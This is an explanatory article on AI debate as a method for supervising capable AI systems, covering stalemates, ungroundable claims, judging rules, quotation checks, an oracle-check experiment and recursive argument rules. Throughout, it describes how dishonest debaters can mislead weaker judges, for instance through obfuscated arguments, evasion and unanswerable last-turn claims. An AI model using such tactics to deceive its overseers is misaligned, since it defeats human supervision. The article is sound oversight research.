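# Stalemates and ungroundable claims in AI debate

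## What an AI debate is and how it can end without an answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which of them wins. The verdict serves as a training reward or as a decision in its own right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped true answers would be easier to defend than false ones, so that a judge could pick the right side without being able to work out the answer alone.

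A debate can end without an answer if it reaches a stalemate, where neither debater can show the judge that the other is wrong. This can also happen if the outcome depends on an ungroundable claim, a claim that neither debater can trace back to anything the judge can check, whether or not it is true.

### Why judges need help

Developers already train AI systems on human judgment. People compare outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to judge. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In the hardest cases, the flaws are too subtle for a person to notice.

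Rating such work by how it looks rewards work that looks good, even if it is wrong. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 research on debate, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they seem to a layperson. The physicist then has little incentive to work hard or be right. *Writeup* also cites a case from OpenAI's work in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip that the human evaluator saw.

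Careful checking is possible in some of these cases, but it takes a lot of work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, uses the drafting of laws as an example. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, wrote New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not notice. To trust a law drafted by a language model, expert lawyers would have to review the whole text, and their review would provide feedback on only one training example. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to judge even the justification that a system more capable than them gives for its own work.

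### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the pair could collude by telling lies that sound consistent.

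The two debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as programs for the board game Go do. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate. The rules do not force either debater to lie. When their answers differ, the debater defending the correct answer is called honest and the one defending a wrong answer is called dishonest, but the judge does not know which is which.

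Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport will not arrive in time, a problem the judge had forgotten. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind again, she resigns and Bob wins.

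The debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say that would help, not when the judge feels sure. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first move and of Alaska after Alice's reply. The debate also follows a single line of argument. If Alice had abandoned Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had turned out to be a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debaters don't list the beaches, temperatures and air fares, so the judge reads a few sentences instead of every consideration that bears on the choice, and relies on the debaters to have picked the ones that matter.

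### Why truth was expected to win

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked to support the total, the debater has to split it, say into five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. If the total is wrong and the parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong too. The honest debater disputes the first part, where the true count is four. The dishonest debater splits it again, into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater disputes the second of these, and the judge can see that it is false by checking five numbers, of which only 7 is prime, instead of counting all the primes up to 20.

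Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as empirical and thought it might hold in some settings and fail in others. Experimental results have so far been mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the outcome depended on who was judging.

They also offered a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm limited to polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such an algorithm can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, it can handle the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to confirm. Adding a second AI system that can attack the proposal extends the range of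 problems further, as does each additional round of reply. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, is much larger than NP.

The proof takes only a few lines. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time check H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when the following statement is true:

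∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, the statement is that there is a first move such that, whatever the reply, there is a next move such that, and so on, until H accepts. This describes a debate. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the moves marked ∃ ("there is"), Bob argues for "no" and chooses the moves marked ∀ ("for every"), and H is the judge. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. So if both play optimally, the debater with the correct answer always wins.

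Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for essentially the same class of problems, the judge can decide correctly after reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out every step of the judge's own computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

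All of this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Counting primes shows why the first assumption matters. The honest debater has to know which half of a count is false in order to dispute it. Anyone can work this out for numbers up to 20, but for all numbers of up to n bits, the best method known to Irving and colleagues takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is far beyond any computer when n is 300. An honest debater who knows that the total is wrong but cannot count the halves has to guess which one to dispute.

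Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Elizabeth Barnes, who led much of the later work at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that unlimited computing power was a totally unreasonable assumption. The researchers had hoped that trained models would have compact ways of thinking about a problem that let them move through an enormous argument as if they had computed all of it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano judged that hope too optimistic in *Debate update*. They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debater has enough computing power to verify.

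### Five reasons a claim may lack support

The vacation debate ended because Alice ran out of replies, but a debate can also reach its limit on statements with the question still open. Irving and colleagues note that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end, and that researchers can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. They would also let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle in the space available, as long as the debater has to defend this claim like any other. A judge who accepted every such claim would never learn anything. Barnes told Filan that her team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

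When a debate stops short, the judge has a claim but nothing checkable to support it. This can happen in five distinct ways.

**The defender gave no support.** OpenAI built a website where two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, while the judge cannot see it. The debaters may lie, but each can also reveal one real pixel. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green but does not reveal it. If Bob knows her claim is false, he can reveal the pixel himself and win, so Irving and colleagues treat his failure to do so as an admission that she is right. Her claim is unsupported but not ungroundable, because she could reveal the pixel and nobody has asked her to.

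**The judge cannot follow the support for a claim.** Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. Bob may be right and his reason complete, but the judge does not know what most of the words mean. The debaters could try to narrow the dispute to an inference so simple that the judge could check it from its form alone. But Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people are good at checking logical steps about things they do not understand, and whether a debater could hide a flaw in a step that looks logical.

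**The argument is too large for either side to check.** RSA-2048 is a 2048-bit number made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody has published the factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, on the grounds that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a standard test that proves the number is not prime, so one of the dishonest debater's two statements about X must be false. But a debater who could reliably identify the false one for any X could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the proof behind the test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They found that people could build arguments of the same kind about ordinary physics problems, where the trick is harder to spot, and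 called them obfuscated arguments.

**The claim comes from experience, and nobody knows an argument for it.** Barnes and colleagues met this problem with a question about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed beyond doubt what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The team dropped such questions because it did not expect debate to work when debaters have evidence but no explanation. AI models may hold a lot of knowledge in this form. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model keeps because it worked throughout training. The model is unlikely to keep a record of how well the rule did on each example, so it cannot show the judge the evidence even if the rule is excellent.

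**The question has no definite answer.** Barnes and Christiano mention the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, and it is unclear whether that makes the sentence false or neither true nor false. They avoided some such cases by having debaters argue over which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true, but others remain. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. For some travellers she would be right. Neither destination would be better for them, and further argument would not change that.

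All five cases can look alike to the judge. One debater asserts the claim, the other denies it, and nothing in the transcript shows who is right. The debaters' explanations are of limited help, because a dishonest debater with no support can say that the support is too technical, too long, or a matter of experience, and an honest debater may have to say the same thing truthfully. Spot checks do not reliably separate the cases either. Barnes and Christiano observe that every step the judge checks is correct in a large sound argument, and almost every step is correct in a large obfuscated one. A fixed rule for unsupported claims will therefore treat some of them wrongly. For example, if the judge always rules against the debater who cannot produce support, a liar loses, but so does an expert whose knowledge comes from long practice.

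## Ruling on a claim that comes without support

A judge who hears an unsupported claim can ignore it, count it against the debater who made it, accept it unless the opponent objects, or check it. In 2020, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski used an example that shows the drawback of each choice. Two debaters disagree about the total of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the judge would need 1,023 additions to find the total without help.

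This judge cannot decide the debate by ignoring bare claims, because neither debater can say anything useful about the total that the judge could confirm at a glance. Penalizing bare claims doesn't help either, since the honest debater has to state sums without proof too. Checking the claims is safe but slow, because even half the list takes 511 additions. Accepting any claim the opponent does not dispute takes much less work. The debaters repeatedly split the disputed total, as in the count of primes, and each time the judge confirms that the two half-sums add up to it. After nine splits they are arguing about two numbers, which the judge adds. By then the judge has done ten additions and accepted nine undisputed sums without checking them.

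A gentler approach is to ask for support before counting a bare claim against the debater who made it. In a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts. The honest debater could then quote an unsupported passage, and the dishonest one would have to produce the sentences that support it. This works if the full argument is short enough to write down. But debate was meant to handle far larger arguments, and for those the judge has to accept some claims that nobody has backed up.

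Human debaters may already count on this. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. In some sessions, two debaters defended opposing answers. In others, called consultancies, a single adviser argued for one answer unopposed. The lone advisers quoted more of the story, 402 characters per round against 362 for the two debaters together. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser quotes more because the adviser's word alone carries little weight, while a debater's claim gains weight when an opponent who has read the same story fails to refute it. The difference is only about a tenth, though, and could have other explanations.

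### What OpenAI told its judges to assume

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can take it as true, since the honest one would have objected to a falsehood. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled, that debater loses, since the other must be the honest one. The judge can therefore look for a single proven lie, which Barnes and colleagues thought could be much easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other.

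Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption would sometimes be false, but defended it by its effect on the debaters. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy. It then doesn't matter how the judge rules between two liars, because neither is playing the best strategy. But this defence applies to debaters that have finished learning. While both are still lying, the judge may give them no credit for lying less, and Barnes and colleagues worried that they might never learn to be honest. A commenter replied that judges would usually catch the more blatant liar first, which would reward lying less. The commenter added that this depends on judges also punishing lies about side issues, since a debater caught in a lie will argue that the point was irrelevant.

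Treating a proven lie as decisive also assumes that honest debaters don't say false things. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because their debaters sometimes misread the story and the judge could not always tell whether a statement was a lie. They asked judges only to estimate which answer was correct. The judges mostly punished lies anyway, and ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious one. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In at least one debate, the honest debater had lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

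### What a concession or a silence implies

In OpenAI's rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, and the opponent can object to any of them. The debater who made the claim either concedes the objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenges it. If the debaters challenge any objections, the debate continues on one of them, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate. Otherwise, the debate stops early and the judge decides based on the argument so far.

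In that case, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that a conceded objection was probably good, meaning the judge would more likely than not have accepted it after a debate. They also told the judge to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious flaws, since the opponent had not pointed any out. These instructions applied only if the debaters still had rounds left. Once the rounds have run out, a debater can't challenge an objection, so the lack of a challenge is little evidence that the objection is right.

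Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that these instructions were wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding does.

Suppose the objection would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, the outcome of the whole debate depends on it, so the honest debater wins 85% of the time. If the honest debater would win 88% of the time after conceding, conceding is the better move. The judge then infers from the concession that the objection was probably valid, although it would have failed 85% of the time.

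Telling the judge to give concessions less weight does not solve the problem. Debaters decide whether to concede by predicting how the judge will react, so any new instruction changes what they concede, and therefore what a concession means. The same is true of silence. Barnes and Christiano's later rules required debaters to give up a small part of their score to continue a dispute. If neither debater does so, the judge can infer that neither expected to gain more than they would have given up, but this does not establish that the claim is true.

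### Demski's objection

In July 2020, Demski considered a judge who ignores such conventions and rules for the side that seems more likely to be right. Demski argued that this would teach the debaters very little, both early and late in training, even though it sounds like the ideal way to judge.

Early in training, both debaters say many false things, so their claims about half-sums are worth little. If one catches the other in a lie, this is weak evidence about who has the right total, because the accuser may be wrong too. Later in training, if one debater answers first, it will pick the correct answer, and the second debater will have to defend a wrong one. A judge who trusts the system knows this, so it believes the first debater and expects the second debater's criticisms to be false. Even if the second debater exposes a real error, the judge may reasonably see it as a slip that does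 not affect the answer. The judge then has no reason to punish the first debater for the error, and without that punishment nothing keeps the first debater honest.

Demski also considered stricter rules. If the judge treats every unanswered claim as true, as in school debating, whoever speaks last has the advantage. If the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, debaters do best by saying as little as possible. Demski imagined a debater who claims that a list adds up to 92 and refuses to say why. The opponent claims that the total is 91, with 50 in the first half and 41 in the second. The first debater calls this a lie, again without giving a reason. The judge cannot add up the list and relies on trust, so the first debater wins. Giving reasons did not help the opponent and only added more statements to defend.

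Christiano replied that under the rule he had in mind, a debater who gives reasons beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the other's, so the debater who said 92 and stopped would lose. How much the judge should believe an unchallenged reason depends on how much debate was left. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess. With N+1 rounds left, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended each statement for N rounds. Christiano granted that this assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He considered it an open research question what to conclude when two conflicting answers could both survive N rounds.

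He also said that the judge should accept a last-round claim of the form "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. If any of them is not, a debater who says "I suspect X" has given a better answer than one who says "definitely X".

A simple win-or-lose verdict can undermine this advice, as Barnes and Christiano noted later that year. Suppose an honest debater says a claim is 98% likely to be true and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If 98% is right, the claim turns out true 98% of the time, and the dishonest debater then looks better. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 bits, relative to the honest one when the claim is true, and loses log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 bits, when it is false.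 On average, exaggerating loses the debater about 0.12 bits per claim.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the judge who gives an honest opinion and suggested training the debaters first on records of human debates, so that they would not depend on verdicts alone for early feedback. Kosoy also pictured debates about yes-or-no questions, with one debater assigned to each side, so that the judge has no reason to trust whoever speaks first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem. But many real questions have the answer "it depends" or rest on a mistaken assumption, and a debater with an assigned side cannot easily say so.

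Demski also pointed out that debaters who know when the debate will end can make indefensible claims in their last turn. A random ending would prevent this, because any claim might still draw a reply. Michael and colleagues set no fixed limit and let the judge decide when to stop, so debaters always had to expect another round. But judges sometimes relied on claims that the opponent had had no chance to answer. In 25% of the human debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, and in 8% they had stopped immediately after changing their minds.

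In a follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed dropping the assumption that one debater is honest. (Factored cognition means answering a large question by splitting it into small ones.) After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one on its merits. A debater gets 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and 0 for conceding or failing to convince, and loses 2 points when the opponent's rebuttal convinces the judge.

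The penalty is set higher than the reward so that debaters won't lie to get the last word. Suppose a debater gives a dishonest rebuttal that the opponent is sure to defeat if the debate continues, and let p be the chance that the debate ends first. With a penalty of 1, the debater's expected gain is 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is always positive. With a penalty of 2, it is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 1/2. Demski later conceded that this was not much of an argument for the unequal scores. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under either scheme.

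A judge who takes nothing on trust also gives up much of what debate was supposed to offer. Demski noted that such a judge has to verify the winning answer personally, which limits this version of debate to problems in NP rather than PSPACE. Michael and colleagues describe a similar fallback, in which the judge rules only for a side that has positively proved its case. They too say this gives up some of the power of the 2018 proposal, where an opponent's failure to refute a claim could serve as proof of it.

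### Quotations the judge can trust

In debates about a text, software can do some of the checking. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters read a story that the judges could not see. When a debater quoted the story, a program searched it for the exact words and labelled the quotation verified if it found them and unverified if not. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

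Michael and colleagues used a similar system with human debaters. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and the website highlighted real quotations in yellow. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* set no limit on quotation. It would have penalised debaters for trying to quote the whole passage, but the amount of quotation stayed about the same during training. Its program marked a quotation as unverified even if the only fault was a harmless copying error. An honest debater could lose evidence this way, but the judge was not told that the debater had lied.

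Verification shows only that the quoted words are in the story, so the judge depends on the opponent to point out when they don't support the debater's answer or when the next paragraph contradicts them. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Debate largely removes this problem because the opponent can quote the missing passage, but only if the opponent thinks of it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

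Most questions do not come with a story to search. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and Anthropic, proposed the broader requirement that debaters support any factual claim with evidence suited to the subject, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. These debates have no fixed structure, and the judge considers the whole exchange instead of one disputed point. The judge can stay at 50-50 if a debater has not made a complete case, even if that debater has argued much better, answered every criticism and been cooperative. The debaters' reward depends on the judge's confidence, so an unsupported claim then earns little or nothing.

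The judge could in principle apply this standard without an opponent, by asking one AI system for a complete argument and checking it. Bowman wanted an opponent because a correct ruling would otherwise depend on the judge never missing a mistake. He accepted that many debates would end undecided, as long as the judge decided the rest correctly. He also acknowledged that the approach fails when even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge.

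### When a few checks do harm

An independent researcher's experiment from April 2026 found that a judge who can check some of the debaters' claims does not always do better than one who can check none. The researcher used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, with their states, political systems and histories, and 106 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts and came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a league called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the league was forced to learn to smelt iron while the rival lost toll revenue. The wrong answer was based on the cost of switching to iron and the rival's continued control of the mountain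 passes.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, making 318 debates in total. Each debate had three rounds, and each side made one statement per round. The debaters could read the description of the continent, but the judge saw only the debate. The judge was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Before ruling, the judge could ask an "oracle", a further copy of the larger model that had the description, a fixed number of questions. The judge could only ask whether the text supported a particular assertion. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if it did, "no" if the text contradicted the assertion, and "not addressed" if the text did not mention it.

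The table shows how often the judge ruled for the dishonest debater.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

The larger judge was wrong in 6 of the 318 debates with no checks and in 30 with two checks. The smaller judge also did worst with two checks. It filled its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) when it tried to ask many questions, so the researcher tested 20 checks only with the larger judge.

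To find out why, the researcher read debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with the oracle rejecting a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". According to the text, the government had paid, but there was no mention of whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", so the honest debater appeared to have said something false.

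About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge took this as a sign that the dishonest debater had the better case. A more accurate oracle would not have prevented these mistakes, because the judge had asked the wrong question and read too much into the answer.

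In both cases the judge used a check on one sentence to decide how far to trust the debater. This is especially dangerous under a rule like OpenAI's, where a proven lie decides the debate, because a single wrong answer from the oracle could make the honest debater lose. The quotation checks carry less of this risk because they compare exact words without interpreting the text, and the only consequence of an unverified quotation is that the judge has no reason to believe it.

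The experiment has several limits. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without checks, although it knew nothing about the fictional continents, so checks could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. That accuracy also suggests that the dishonest debaters were not very good. They had no strategy beyond arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible, and both models were far behind the best available in 2026. The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence of a recovery, because a judge with a 1.9% error rate would still get all 39 debates right nearly half the time, and one with a 5.3% error rate would do so about one time in eight.

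An applicant on Manifund, a website where researchers raise money for projects, proposes repeating the experiment with a better oracle, larger models and more effective dishonest strategies. The applicant, who works with the original researcher, says the most likely disappointing result is finding that the first experiment's design caused the harm. The page showed no money raised.

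## Breaking a disputed claim into smaller ones

When a judge cannot check a claim, the debaters can break it into smaller ones. They support the claim with subclaims, pick one they disagree about, and argue about that one alone. They repeat this process, called recursion, until they reach a leaf, a claim small enough for the judge to decide directly. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of AI judges ruling on programming problems and logic puzzles, describes the hope behind recursion, which is that the judge can reject a large claim by disproving a small, local claim it depends on.

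Recursively breaking a claim into smaller ones is better suited to refuting it than to confirming it. If one of the smallest claims is false, that can be enough to refute the argument that depends on it. If it is true, that shows only that the argument holds at the point the opponent challenged. The results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* fit this pattern, since debate made judges less likely to accept a wrong answer but no less likely to reject a correct one.

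### The procedure

Barnes and colleagues wrote detailed rules for recursion. At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other an objection to it. The round then goes as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument for their side at the same time, using two to four subclaims. The argument and the statement it supports can have at most 250 characters together.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and writes objections, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can target a single subclaim or the way the subclaims fit together.
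3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. If any objection has been challenged, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and the debaters set the others aside.
5. If the debaters have challenged nothing, or have used up their rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

The judge also receives the earlier rounds, but mainly as context for the last one. If every claim has three subclaims and the debate runs for six rounds, the full argument would have 3⁶ = 729 leaves. Each round contains at most 1,000 characters of arguments and objections, so the judge reads at most 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words.

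Barnes and colleagues had no rule for choosing among the challenged objections, so they let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder. In principle the choice should not matter, because an honest debater who makes only true subclaims, raises only valid objections and challenges only invalid ones is right in every open dispute.

The count of primes up to 20 illustrates the rules and includes a complication that the simpler version leaves out. Once the debaters have narrowed the dispute to the primes up to 10, the dishonest debater supports the false total of five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

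The word "between" leaves open whether 5 belongs to the second group. If it does, both counts are right, because the first group contains 2, 3 and 5 and the second contains 5 and 7. But their sum is not the number of primes up to 10, because it includes 5 twice. If 5 does not belong to the second group, adding the counts would be a valid way to get the total, but the second count is wrong because 7 is the only prime left in that group.

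The honest debater asks for the definition in symbols, in an exchange the judge does not see at first. The dishonest debater answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater objects that this range contains only one prime, which the judge can confirm. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

### A box that produces endless electricity

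In arithmetic, everyone agrees on what counts as a leaf. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed a harder example with a commenter called bhauth. They were writing in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the company's recent safety research.

bhauth argued that people often doubt a claim because things of that type are rare, and that measuring how rare they are can be too expensive. Shah replied that an AI system which knows that something is rare should be able to explain how it knows. To argue that snow is rare in Africa, Shah would cite weather data or point out that most of the continent is near the Equator, not visit randomly chosen places to look for snow.

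bhauth then imagined an inventor with a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. A sceptic debates the inventor in front of the sceptic's boss, who knows no physics. The sceptic says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs in a device, the box powers it, and the boss finds this very convincing. If the debaters try to settle the general principle by sampling things that might run forever, the inventor can point to the sun and the stars. They have shone for as long as anyone has watched, and nobody can wait for them to burn out.

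Shah thought the sceptic should at least be able to explain that the demonstration does not establish the conclusion, since a box can produce some electricity without producing an endless supply. For the principle itself, Shah proposed recursion, starting with four subclaims:

- Energy can change form, but nothing can create or destroy it.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box does not have an infinite source of energy.
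- If the other three subclaims are true, the box cannot produce infinite electricity.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of these, and the debate continues on that one alone. Shah expected bhauth to consider the first, conservation of energy, the hardest. If the inventor disputes it, the sceptic can say that experimenters have tested the principle many times, that the results favour it, that scientists overwhelmingly accept it, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect it. The sceptic also has to defend the step from this evidence to high confidence in the principle. Shah thought further disputes would probably lead to something concrete fairly quickly. The boss could then reach the right verdict without understanding why such a box is impossible.

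bhauth did not think the debaters could get from the general principle to a practical number of experiments. Physicists do it with abstractions such as potential energy, entropy and Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries in the laws of physics. Without these, the debaters would have to consider every type of machine separately. bhauth asked what would happen if the boss wanted to know what energy was and nobody could explain it.

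bhauth also objected that the first subclaim is not strictly correct, citing Einstein's equation E = mc², which relates mass to energy. The sceptic can repair the statement by counting mass as a form of energy. But the repair introduces another concept that the boss doesn't know, and a sceptic who leaves it out gives the inventor an inaccuracy to attack.

Part of the disagreement was about whether the sceptic may appeal to scientific consensus. An AI system might know things that no authority the judge trusts has accepted, and would then have to argue for them without that support. Shah thought this was probably still possible in a larger debate, but found it hard to work out how the debate would go without knowing in more detail why physicists believe in conservation of energy. Neither showed how a judge who knows no physics and cannot rely on physicists would reach a leaf.

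Shah thought a judge given unlimited time and explanation could understand the debaters' concepts, and did not think debate had to work for a judge who never could. Shah also wanted to keep the gap in ability between judge and debaters small. bhauth replied that differences in ability between people are already large enough to prevent such understanding. Shah considered ordinary arguments a poor comparison, because they are much shorter and usually aim for mutual understanding.

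The two debaters are also supposed to be copies of the same AI system with the same information. The sceptic should therefore normally know how the inventor is tricking the boss, and can explain it. Using copies does not help if both believe that the box works. Shah considered that case outside the scope of debate, which aims for the best answer the AI system's knowledge allows. It also does not help if both know from theory that the box cannot work but neither can find the inventor's specific mistake. Shah expected the recursive approach to have this problem too, since an argument may be too large for either debater to search.

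### How OpenAI tested the rules

Barnes and colleagues tried recursion with human debaters several years before Shah and bhauth discussed it. In their first experiments, in 2019, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then read the transcripts and gave verdicts. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything, and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer.

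The team gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates were also unreliable with better judges, even when smart, motivated people spent about an hour on a debate and could interact with the debaters. The team decided to improve the rules before measuring small differences between methods. Its new target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

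The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to predict what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating ice already displaces the same amount of water as it melts into. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often got wrong. It avoided questions with a single decisive argument because it was more interested in answers that depend on several lines of reasoning.

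The researchers worked mostly with people inside the project. They ran debates under one set of rules until something went wrong, described the problem as precisely as they could, and changed the rules to fix it. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions and with rewards for anyone who could break it.

In the later trials, Barnes and Christiano used judges from another online service, Positly, and again found many of them inattentive. They began accepting only people who correctly answered all five questions in a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful readers who would still find the debate questions hard. They also let debaters ask a "question-definer" what the wording of a puzzle meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

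The trials were better suited to finding faults than to measuring accuracy, because the rules kept changing and the team had dropped the comparison with simpler methods. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledged that rules that reliably defeated human liars might not work against superhuman AI debaters.

### Rules for debates that got stuck

The team introduced recursion because dishonest debaters were evading questions. In one free-text debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. Under the new rules, a debater has to concede or challenge every objection, and cannot avoid one by changing the subject.

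Dishonest debaters also benefited from deciding how to approach a problem. They would divide it up misleadingly and then make true claims within that framework, so the honest debater spent the debate criticising their argument instead of presenting a better one. For this reason, under the rules, both debaters write their own arguments at the same time.

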